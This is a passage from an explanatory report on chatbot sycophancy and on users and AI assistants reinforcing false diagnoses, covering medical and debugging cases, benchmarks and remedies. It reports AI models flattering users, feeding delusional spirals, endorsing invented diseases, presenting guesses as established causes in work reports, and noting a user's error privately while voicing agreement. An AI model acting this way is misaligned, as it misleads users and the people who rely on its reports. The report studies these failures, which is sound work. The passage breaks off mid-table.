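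The remaining risk to the informed user is small, though. If someone starts at even odds and correctly understands how the evidence reaches her, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. The informed user assumes that every level of π is equally likely. If that is true of the chatbots she meets, her average chance of becoming that sure of a falsehood is no higher than about 1%. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

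Real users don't reason this well. In 2025, over long conversations with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks wrongly came to believe that he had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. His transcripts show that his belief continued to grow even after he began to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy. He had reason to think the praise might be unreliable, but he couldn't tell from that alone whether the mathematics was wrong.

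### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated user has only two possibilities to consider, and one of them is always true, so evidence against one is evidence for the other. Most diagnoses aren't like this, which makes the simulation too optimistic. The shop owner and her assistant never discussed security certificates, and no amount of evidence about databases would have led them to do so.

It is too pessimistic because it gives the user no source of information except the chatbot. Suppose that after twelve net supporting replies she learns something elsewhere that is 20 times more likely if vaccines are safe. Her odds fall from 130:1 to 6.5:1 and her belief from 99% to 87%, which cancels the effect of more than seven supporting replies.

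Chandra and colleagues regard their logical user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit doesn't quite hold for the user who thinks the chatbot is impartial, because she trusts every reply fully. People in the sunscreen study who rated a chatbot as less trustworthy than a scientist would presumably give its replies less weight. Someone who multiplied her odds by 1.2 instead of 1.5 would need 26 net supporting replies, rather than 12, to pass 99%. However, the simulated user receives a new fact every time, while a real chatbot may restate a point in different words, and a user might count it again.

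The simulated chatbot also responds only to the user's latest opinion. Its own earlier replies don't affect what it says next, although the experiments by Laban and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's earlier replies matter a great deal.

### Mutual reinforcement in real conversations

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot and its user reinforce each other's beliefs. The chatbot tends to agree with the user and adapt to its context, while the user tends to look for confirmation and may have few other people to talk to. They compare the result to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. They are mainly concerned about people with mental health conditions, who may find it harder to test their beliefs against reality.

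The user in Chandra's simulations is logical and has no particular weakness, while Dohnány and colleagues emphasise vulnerable people. The accounts are compatible, since flattery could mislead anyone a little and some people much more. The 2025 preprint of *Technological folie à deux* also reports 300 conversations between GPT-4o-mini and simulated users, in which each side's paranoia increased the other's. But a language model playing a paranoid person may just be good at continuing a paranoid conversation, so this is much better evidence about chatbots than about people.

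*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people's chats. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. The participants or their families had reported psychological harm. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Brooks helped put the researchers in touch with participants. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

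A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The paper gives the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sycophancy, which includes summarising what the user had said. The chatbot did this in 36.3% of messages, but many helpful assistants do it too. More worryingly, 37.5% of its messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

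Because of how the researchers found the participants, these percentages don't apply to ordinary users. Without a comparison group, the study also can't show that sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in harmless ones. Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create ‘Amplification Spiral’ that Could Trigger ‘AI Psychosis’* reports that a much larger analysis, of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, also identified sycophantic validation as a major way chatbots distort users' view of reality.

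Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 people, apparently the same ones, to study what kept the delusions going. They fitted a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from who endorsed one earlier and how long ago. The table shows how much each kind of influence multiplied those odds on average, and how many messages the affected person or chatbot sent before the influence of a single message halved.

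| Influence | Average effect on the odds | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.5 messages |
| User on their own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.4 messages |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.5 | 0.8 messages |
| User on chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.5 messages |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded within a few replies. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages did more to keep the delusion going. This suggests that public discussion, which mostly blames sycophancy, has overlooked this tendency. The result also fits the findings on unfinished instructions, although those came from simulated users and much more ordinary tasks.

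Mehta and colleagues' model predicted the messages much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot. One would expect this if each reinforced the other, but it doesn't prove cause and effect. If a user writes "go on", that message doesn't endorse a delusion, so the model would attribute the chatbot's next delusional message to the chatbot's own earlier ones, even though the user had asked for more. Something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, could also affect many of the user's messages in a row.

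An experiment could settle the question, but encouraging delusions would be unethical. Researchers could instead use harmless puzzles like the 2-4-6 puzzle and edit the transcript halfway through. They would remove the chatbot's earlier support for a wrong rule from some conversations and the user's statements of that rule from others, then see which change did more to help the pair find the right rule.

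## When a user and an assistant pursue a false diagnosis

People who ask a chatbot about tiredness or a failing program usually want to know the cause, and a wrong idea has many chances to grow as they look for it. The assistant can't examine a patient and often can't see the machine, so it relies on what the user reports, which depends partly on what the user guesses the cause is. The shop owner pasted in a database log because she suspected the database. If she had suspected her servers, she might have pasted in a list of failed requests, which could have shown that they had all gone to the same server.

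Most symptoms fit several causes. A slow query, an overloaded server and an expired certificate can each stop a checkout page from working, and poor sleep, anaemia and dozens of medicines can each make someone tired. When the evidence doesn't favour any one cause, the user and the assistant tend to investigate whichever was named first.

The first cause a chatbot suggests may depend on chance. In Developer Way's *Debugging with AI* (2026), a web developer tested Claude Opus 4.5 on faults planted in a small web application. One fault made two loading screens appear in succession when someone opened the profile page from the home page, but only one when they refreshed it. The developer described this without suggesting a cause, and each time they entered the same prompt, the model gave a different root cause and different fixes. A user who asked only once would have seen only one of these explanations.

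One of the fixes removed the extra loading screen but caused new errors when the page was refreshed. The model usually gave a wrong reason for the page's behaviour on refresh. A fix can therefore remove a symptom without confirming the diagnosis behind it.

An assistant can also present a guess as fact when it reports on its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies inaccurate reports by coding agents, assistants that can edit and run programs themselves. In 25 of these inaccurate reports (7.4%), the agent presented an observation or a hypothesis as the established cause. That figure doesn't show how often agents do this across all their reports. A user who reads such a report, or an assistant that starts its next session from it, has little reason to look for another cause.

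### Five clues that should change nothing

In this invented example, a man has felt tired since about the time he started taking a beta-blocker, a medicine that slows the heart. Suppose the only possible causes are the medicine (A) and anaemia (B), a shortage of healthy red blood cells. Anaemia is three times as likely, so the odds of A against B are 1 to 3, and the medicine has a 25% chance of being the cause.

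The man suspects the medicine and asks an assistant about it. Over the next half hour, he mentions dizziness when he stands up, breathlessness on the stairs, headaches in the evening, cold hands and trouble concentrating. If each of these five symptoms is equally probable under either cause, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds should still be 1 to 3 after all five.

The case against the medicine seems to the man to be growing, because each time he mentions a symptom, the assistant truthfully replies that beta-blockers can cause it. If he treats each reply as doubling the odds that the medicine is to blame, those odds rise from 1:3 to 32:3, and his belief rises from 25% to 91%.

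He then has a blood test, and the result is 20 times more probable if he has anaemia. The blood test is a discriminating test, one whose result depends on which of two explanations is true.

| | Correct odds, A to B | Correct belief in A | The man's odds | The man's belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 3 | 25% | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| After five clues | 1 to 3 | 25% | 32 to 3 | 91% |
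| After the blood test | 1 to 60 | under 2% | 32 to 60 | 35% |

He interprets the blood test correctly, but his belief is still about 20 times too high, at 35%. With a belief that high, he might well stop taking the tablets, and stopping a beta-blocker suddenly can be dangerous. He would need a second, independent result of the same strength to bring his belief below 3%.

The user asked whether each symptom fit the medicine, when he should have asked whether it fit the medicine better than it fit anaemia. The assistant correctly answered every question he asked. Asking whether the tiredness began before he took the first tablet would have helped more than all five clues.

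### A job that hung once in a hundred runs

In *When AI Gets Desperate*, an engineer at Monaco describes a real search that went wrong in a similar way. Every few days, a job that uploaded a data file hung forever without reporting an error. About one upload in a hundred failed this way, and running the job again always worked. The engineer tried several times to find the cause with an AI assistant.

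The upload job used Celery, an open-source library, to pass its work to other programs, and Celery returned the results through Redis, a fast data store. Hundreds of other jobs used the same tools without trouble. The table shows how the search went.

| Who introduced it | Assumption or question | What was wrong or right about it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The fault must be in the upload code, because only uploads hang. | A shared tool could also fail only when a job used it in the way uploads did. |
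| Assistant | The job's main process is the one to examine. | The main process only supervised the job, which ran in a second process. |
| Assistant | Network trouble, full queues and crashed workers aren't to blame. | All of this was true, but the list of possible causes was incomplete. |
| Assistant | The unusual way the upload code groups its tasks causes the hang. | This matched the engineer's idea, but nobody had seen it happen. |
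| Engineer | "What about other processes?" | The assistant examined the second process and found where the job was stuck. |

The fault was in Celery. While Celery sends a message to Redis, it holds a lock that keeps other operations off the connection. If Python clears a discarded result from memory at that moment, Celery's clean-up code tries to take the same lock. The program then hangs, waiting for a lock it already holds. Uploads were the only jobs at Monaco that sent a task, used its result, discarded it and then sent another, so only they could hang in this way.

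The engineer's first clue was therefore accurate, but it fitted both explanations. A more useful clue may have been that every job that hung had exactly 216 bytes of unread data on its Redis connection. Random network trouble was very unlikely to produce the same number each time, but the engineer didn't recognise this clue's importance until later.

The engineer almost accepted the assistant's theory and drafted the change to the upload code. Trying out that change wouldn't have shown much. If one upload in a hundred hangs, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the next hundred will all finish even if the change does nothing. Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 300 uploads without a hang.

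The engineer and the assistant both contributed to the error and to its correction. The engineer pushed the assistant towards the upload code, the assistant chose the wrong process, and its finding seemed to confirm what the engineer already thought. Then the engineer asked a better question, and the assistant made the measurement that answered it. The account is the engineer's recollection, so it can't show whether the assistant would have looked elsewhere without that push.

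### The last explanation left

Monaco's engineer describes a second case, in which the company's costs for processing email suddenly rose. Its program normally fetched mail in small steps, but it had sometimes fetched old messages rapidly for an hour and then stopped. The assistant ruled out every other explanation it came up with and concluded that someone had run a script by hand. The engineer was only half convinced but accepted the theory because people were waiting for an answer.

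A script that someone runs by hand leaves no record, so the engineer asked everyone who might have written one, and they all denied it. The engineer then suspected a teammate who was away that week and mentioned his name to others. When the teammate came back and denied it too, the engineer returned to the evidence and eventually found the cause. Gmail delivers long lists of messages in pages, and Monaco's program left out the date limits when it requested the second page, so Gmail kept sending older and older mail.

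Ruling out the alternatives proves a theory only if the list of alternatives is complete. Suppose the assistant lists five possible causes, each with a 16% chance of being right, which leaves a 20% chance that the cause is something nobody has thought of. If it correctly rules out four, the fifth has a 16/36, or 44%, chance of being right, so the only explanation left on the list is still more likely to be wrong than right.

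The engineer also argues that long searches tend to end with theories that are hard to test. People can check an easy theory in a minute and drop it if it's wrong, but a hard one can survive because nobody has the time or means to check it. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't mean most hard-to-test theories are false. The engineer chose these two cases because they were unusually tricky.

### An assistant that kept finding new causes

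In the Monaco cases, the user came to believe the assistant, at least in part. *The Show Is Happening Right Now and Nothing Works* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a search in which the user rejected one wrong cause after another. Christopher Meiklejohn, a distributed systems researcher, had built a music app with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On the night of an important concert, the app's users couldn't change whether they were attending in person or watching from home, and the iPhone lock screen no longer showed the current song.

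Claude read the program for more than half an hour without testing anything. Meiklejohn finally got Claude to send a request to the server, and the reply showed that the server was treating the concert as a past event. The program compared dates in Coordinated Universal Time, which had moved to the next day at 8 p.m. on the US East Coast.

Claude attributed the lock screen problem to a setting for the version of the iPhone's operating system. Meiklejohn pointed out that the setting had been there from the start and that the feature had worked at about 20 concerts. Claude then suggested several other causes without testing them. The search ended when Meiklejohn found an error message identifying the failing function in the Errors tab of the browser's developer tools. The latest version of the operating system was stricter about something the app had always done.

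Meiklejohn was right to reject the setting, but his argument would also have ruled out the real causes. Both faults were in old code that failed only in new conditions, one after 8 p.m. and the other on a newer operating system. Something that used to work is less likely to be the cause, but it still can be.

### Wrong suggestions in controlled tests

People can write about a false diagnosis only after discovering it was false, so their accounts can't show how often such errors happen or how many go unnoticed. Experiments can at least measure how much a user's wrong idea harms the result.

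In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), Huang, Mustafin and colleagues randomly assigned about 25 programmers to fix faulty programs with or without AI help, mainly from GPT-4o mini. A mathematical proof tool checked each fix. Overall, the programmers without AI solved more tasks correctly. Huang and colleagues also watched session recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. One group, which they call "the prejudiced", built their prompts around an idea they already had, such as that the program's specification was at fault, and almost never got a working fix directly from the AI.

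Some programmers also got stuck in what Huang and colleagues call a "hallucination loop". The model guessed at a fix that was wrong, the programmer tried it, the proof tool rejected it, and they tried again without understanding why the fix had failed. The experiment was small and used a weak model by current standards. The programmers' ideas also weren't assigned at random, so those who fixated on one idea may simply have been less skilled.

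In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test and supplied the wrong ideas themselves. The name comes from the "XY problem", in which someone asks for help with their attempted solution, X, instead of the underlying problem, Y. In most of the tests, the researchers gave a language model the correct answer to a task and had it write a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think the issue is in…" followed by the wrong place. They then added this suggestion to the task's instructions and changed nothing else.

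The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, first normally and then with the wrong suggestion. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro consist mostly of repairs to real software, and Terminal-Bench covers tasks such as configuring a server.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 | 53.8 → 37.2 | 67.4 → 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 |
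| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 71.0 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 61.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 76.5 → 58.0 |

The wrong suggestions reduced the score in 14 of these 15 comparisons. Newer models' scores didn't always fall less. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell much less than 3.5 Flash's on Terminal-Bench, but slightly more on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best at ordinary repairs on SWE-bench Verified, but its score fell more than any Gemini model's there. Comparisons between companies are less precise on Terminal-Bench, because each Gemini model wrote its own misleading suggestions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote those for Claude and GPT.

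The models' written reasoning shows that those that failed had often accepted the user's suggestion almost immediately, usually without examining it. The successful models either noticed the problem early or gradually gathered evidence against the suggestion by running tools. Some models began to treat the user's idea as their own hypothesis. A user who later reads "I suspect the problem is in this file" could easily mistake it for an independent finding.

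The models often recovered from a bad start on a repair by running the program's tests. When Wu and colleagues told the models always to follow the misleading suggestion, the models still solved between 50.2% and 60.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Monaco's assistant had no such test because the fault occurred too rarely to reproduce on demand.

A model may also identify a user's mistake in its private reasoning but leave it out of its reply. In simulated customer-service conversations, the models noted the problem in their reasoning about 92% of the time. In those cases, the three Gemini models still expressed no disagreement to the customer 23% to 34% of the time. The customer would probably take such a reply as agreement.

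For the SWE-bench Verified scores, Wu and colleagues put their false suggestion in place of any cause or fix suggested in the original bug report. Some of the loss could therefore come from removing a good hint. That can't explain much of the loss for the two older Gemini models, which both recovered nearly all of it when the instructions identified the false suggestion. Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, recovered only about a quarter of its loss.

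### Patients with their own diagnosis

Patients often struggle to get a correct diagnosis from a chatbot even when they have no fixed idea of the cause. In a randomised trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual sources. The models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out details that the models needed. The models date from 2024, and the trial didn't test whether patients and chatbots reinforced each other's errors, but it shows that accuracy can fall sharply when the patient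 decides what to report.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In 2025, Riley became convinced through his conversations with an AI that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited and misdescribed. They contradicted the AI, but Riley still refused treatment. By the time he relented it was too late, and he died of his cancer. The paper describes the AI both as convincing Riley and as reinforcing what he believed, so it isn't clear whether he or the AI first raised the idea.

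The experiment tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. Each model read a patient's symptoms and listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then insisted on a diagnosis three times. It added no symptoms, so any move towards the patient's view was a response to the insistence.

The patient's belief came in five levels: the correct diagnosis, a similar but wrong one, an unrelated disease, an unrelated organ and an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". The simulated patient also argued in one of four ways:

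- An anxious patient cited things read online.
- An avoidant patient preferred a less frightening diagnosis.
- A third patient reported that other AI systems disagreed.
- A fourth claimed to have a rare condition and a long history of being dismissed by doctors.

On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was similar to the correct diagnosis. They did this most often, in 43.0% of conversations, with the patient who claimed to have a rare condition. The averages for the other three patients ranged from 12.6% to 21.9%.

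The table compares two current consumer models with Google's open Gemma model and MedGemma, a version with extra medical training. It shows how often each changed its leading diagnosis when the patient proposed a similar wrong one, and how often it adopted an invented disease.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
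| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the similar wrong diagnosis only 10.7% and 15.7% of the time, so they often changed to one that neither they nor the patient had first proposed. When a patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, more often than with most patients who named one. The models seem to have reacted to the objection at least as much as to the diagnosis a patient suggested.

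A model's first diagnosis may be wrong, so changing it doesn't always make the answer worse. The MedQA cases, which resemble medical licensing exam questions, measure the harm more clearly. When the patient insisted on a similar but wrong diagnosis, every model's accuracy fell, by between 11.3 and 31.9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points. They were better at resisting the patient's diagnosis than at keeping a correct one.

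The simulated patients described their symptoms in more clinical detail than most people would, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. Real users might get better or worse results.

### Why models abandon a correct medical answer

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested five open models on 500 factual medical questions. They varied who the user claimed to be, what evidence the user offered, when the false claim appeared and whether the model had the verified answer in its instructions. They ran each of the 48 combinations ten times per question and model, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

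When the false claim was part of the user's first message, the models endorsed it 2.53% of the time. When the user challenged a correct answer, the models gave way 6.99% of the time. They gave way 9.01% of the time to users who claimed to be doctors and 5.05% of the time to laypeople. Including the verified answer in the instructions lowered the rate after a challenge only slightly, from 7.80% to 6.30%.

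Invented sources had opposite effects depending on when they appeared. Citing several made-up guidelines raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% in a first message, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% after the model had answered. Ping and colleagues found that two models used a larger share of their reasoning to check the user's claim and evidence when these came after the answer. A model may use a fake source to build its answer if the source comes with the question, but can examine the source separately if it has already answered.

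When a challenged model devoted more than 40% of its reasoning to re-examining its own answer instead of the medical facts, it abandoned that answer about 77% of the time, compared with less than 2% when it devoted little of its reasoning to its own answer. This doesn't prove that self-examination causes the reversal, because a model may examine its answer more when it is already leaning towards changing it.

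These rates are much lower than the 23.2% that Manoranjan and colleagues found. The models differed, and Ping's users objected once instead of three times, but the type of question probably matters too. A factual question, such as how a disease is inherited, has one answer that a model may have learned, while a list of symptoms usually fits several diseases and leaves more room for the model to switch answers. Even among factual questions, the rate ranged from 1.8% for general descriptions of a disease to 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk.

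Newer models did better in some of these comparisons. When challenged, Qwen2.5-72B gave way 9.45% of the time, while the newer Qwen3-235B, which reasons before it answers, gave way 2.69% of the time. But reasoning alone didn't keep a model from giving way, since a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 had the highest rate, 14.12%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, 0.41%, but it also judged every reply, including its own. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 480 trials.

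### Doctors shown wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead even doctors, who know much more than most patients about which symptoms separate one disease from another. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

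The doctors offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the errors didn't lower scores on the other cases, scores on the affected cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

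Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions, but not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, and there was no conversation, so the study measures trust in a machine's verdict, not the effect of a chatbot's arguments.

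Showing doctors a model's reasoning may not help them notice that an answer is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased response from a model. Showing them the model's reasoning as well didn't reduce the effect. The estimates support the direction of the effect but are too imprecise to establish its size.

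### When the assistant or the user is right

An assistant's advice often corrects a wrong diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an assistant that cited medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After using the assistant, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, almost five corrections for each new error. The assistant ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the strongest model available.

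The doctors were more willing to change their minds when a citation seemed to support the assistant's answer, whether or not that answer was right. When a doctor was wrong and the assistant was right, the doctor adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34.0% if none did. When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the assistant, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so doctors who already found the answer convincing may have read the citation more generously.

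Trials of doctors using general chatbots have had less consistent results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. The 2024 result suggests that doctors sometimes ignore or misuse good advice. In Chanda's study too, doctors kept a wrong answer or chose another wrong one in 61 of the 171 cases where the assistant was right.

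Assistants can also ignore a user who is right. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) complains that Claude would spend twenty minutes reinvestigating the server after he told it that the server's response was fine and the fault was in the part of the app that users see. He eventually added a rule to the project's instructions telling Claude to respect his judgement about where a fault was. This is one frustrated developer's account, but a user's suggestion often contains useful information. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) found that removing suggested fixes from bug reports significantly reduced coding agents' success, and that also removing clues about where to look reduced it most.

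Developers therefore can't solve the problem by training assistants to distrust users. GPT 5.5 lost 16.5 points on SWE-bench Verified when the suggestion was wrong. If a right suggestion raised its score by 5.5 points (an invented figure), users would need to be right more than three times as often as they were wrong for their suggestions to help overall. To find out whether suggestions do help overall, researchers would have to give the same model right and wrong suggestions on the same tasks, and measure how often real users' suggestions are right.

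## What interrupts a shared error

The shop owner named a suspected cause in her first question and chose which log the assistant saw. The assistant's replies stayed in the context, and neither she nor the assistant looked at anything that could have proved the theory wrong. A remedy can act on any of these steps, but researchers have tested some remedies much more thoroughly than others.

### Supplying evidence

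Web search gives an assistant something to work from besides its memory and the user's account. Fan and colleagues found with HalluHard that web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It did more to stop models from inventing sources than to make them report sources correctly.

Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links their searches returned. The models presumably relied on abstracts and snippets instead. A user who has the full document can paste it in.

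Search also exposes the assistant to bad sources, which can mislead it more than the user does. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on questions they had answered correctly, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim was attributed to an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Claims presented as results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive. A whole web page might give a model more reasons for doubt than the short attributions used in the study, but chatbots repeated the claim in the bixonimania papers even though those papers were full of such reasons.

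Even accurate pages can mislead if the assistant looks only for support for the suspected cause, just as a flattering chatbot can mislead while saying only true things. Searching for the exact error message without the suspected cause should return a wider range of explanations, which makes it a sensible but untested precaution.

Checking sources against one another before answering has experimental support. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided the facts about a patient or a disaster among several AI agents. They gave one agent misleading evidence and added false facts to the agents' shared notes. The agents answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time but identified the unreliable source only 14.3% of the time. The false facts often didn't matter to the question, so they stayed in the notes. When a model later wrote a broader clinical plan from notes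 that still contained false facts, the plan conflicted with the one based on correct notes 43% of the time.

Wan and colleagues then made the agents look for conflicts and then check each shared fact before answering. On average, this made them roughly four times as likely to identify the bad source and raised the rate of correct answers by 17.6%. The task was easier than real life in one respect, because exactly one agent was unreliable. Someone reading search results doesn't know how many are wrong.

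### Changing the question

A user can also leave the suspected cause out of the conversation, or at least avoid presenting it as a belief. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how wording affects replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 40 questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into statements of varying certainty. The models showed almost no sycophancy when replying to the questions but much more when replying to the statements, most of all when the user expressed a firm conviction.

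In one experiment, rewriting a user's statement as a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. This worked best when one model rewrote the message and passed only the question to another, so the second model never received the user's opinion. The questions had no clear right answers, and language models scored the replies for things like flattery and excessive agreement, so the experiment doesn't show that the rewording made answers more accurate.

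A question can still name a suspect, as the shop owner's did, and softening the suspicion may not help. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" about 27 percentage points more often than with the same sentence ending in "right?" This may be partly because "maybe" can turn the sentence into a question about whether Luna might be better. Newer models tend to resist "right?", but nearly all the models agreed more when the user said they had settled on Luna. Mentioning the rival name in a neutral question lowered agreement from 48% to 31%. The figures may not carry over to diagnosis, since the questions were about preferences and had one-word answers, but they suggest leaving a preference out rather than hedging it.

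*SWAY* (2026) tested another method, which makes the model consider the opposite of the user's assumption. The model answers first with the user's assumption in place, then with the opposite assumption, then from general knowledge, and then with the user's assumption set aside, before giving its final answer. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, while a plain instruction not to be sycophantic left it unchanged or made it worse. On some questions, Claude Haiku overcorrected and leaned against the user's assumption.

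Users give each other similar advice. One person quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) suggests asking about both the benefits and the drawbacks of bananas, so that the chatbot can't predict which answer the user wants. The experiments support that advice on tone and agreement. The evidence is weaker for two other common recommendations, describing only what one has observed and asking for several rival causes before any diagnosis. The *SWAY* method comes closest to the second, but it compares two answers to a yes-or-no question rather than producing a list of causes.

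Both recommendations make sense for a problem with many possible causes, but users' suspicions are sometimes right, and coding agents do worse when bug reports leave out good clues. A user can describe the observations first, get a list of possible causes, and then mention the suspicion.

### Starting a new conversation

A new conversation removes the assistant's earlier replies from the context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm those replies do, using real conversations continued by GPT-5.2. A language model judged that 14.3% of 729 replies had wrongly carried something over from an earlier one. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The assistant copied a UMAP setting from the old code into the new code, which caused a bug. It wrote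 correct code when the old code was not in the context.

For each of the 96 replies with the three most common kinds of carried-over error, Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier replies in the conversation with unrelated text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found none of the errors. Some might have disappeared on any second attempt, since replies vary from run to run, but probably not all 96.

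Deleting the whole conversation made replies much worse, because the model also lost the user's messages. Replacing each of the assistant's replies with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping the full text. In a diagnosis, though, a summary such as "the update caused the failures" would carry the error into the new conversation. Carrying over dates, error messages and test results, but not the suspected cause, would be safer.

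### Training models to resist pressure

Developers can also train the assistant to agree less readily. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports an early success with Google's PaLM models, which would endorse a wrong sum if the user did, even when they could otherwise identify it as wrong. Training on artificial examples stopped them from following the user's incorrect opinion. It worked best when the researchers removed examples that the model couldn't answer correctly on its own, perhaps because a model can't learn to keep to a correct answer that it can't produce.

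A model trained to stand firm may also ignore good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model dropped a right answer when the user merely objected, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when it received a reference note. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points, for two versions of a small Llama 3.1 model. One version learned only to resist pressure, and the other also learned to accept evidence.

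| Test | Gave in to pressure, first version | Accepted evidence, first version | Gave in to pressure, second version | Accepted evidence, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
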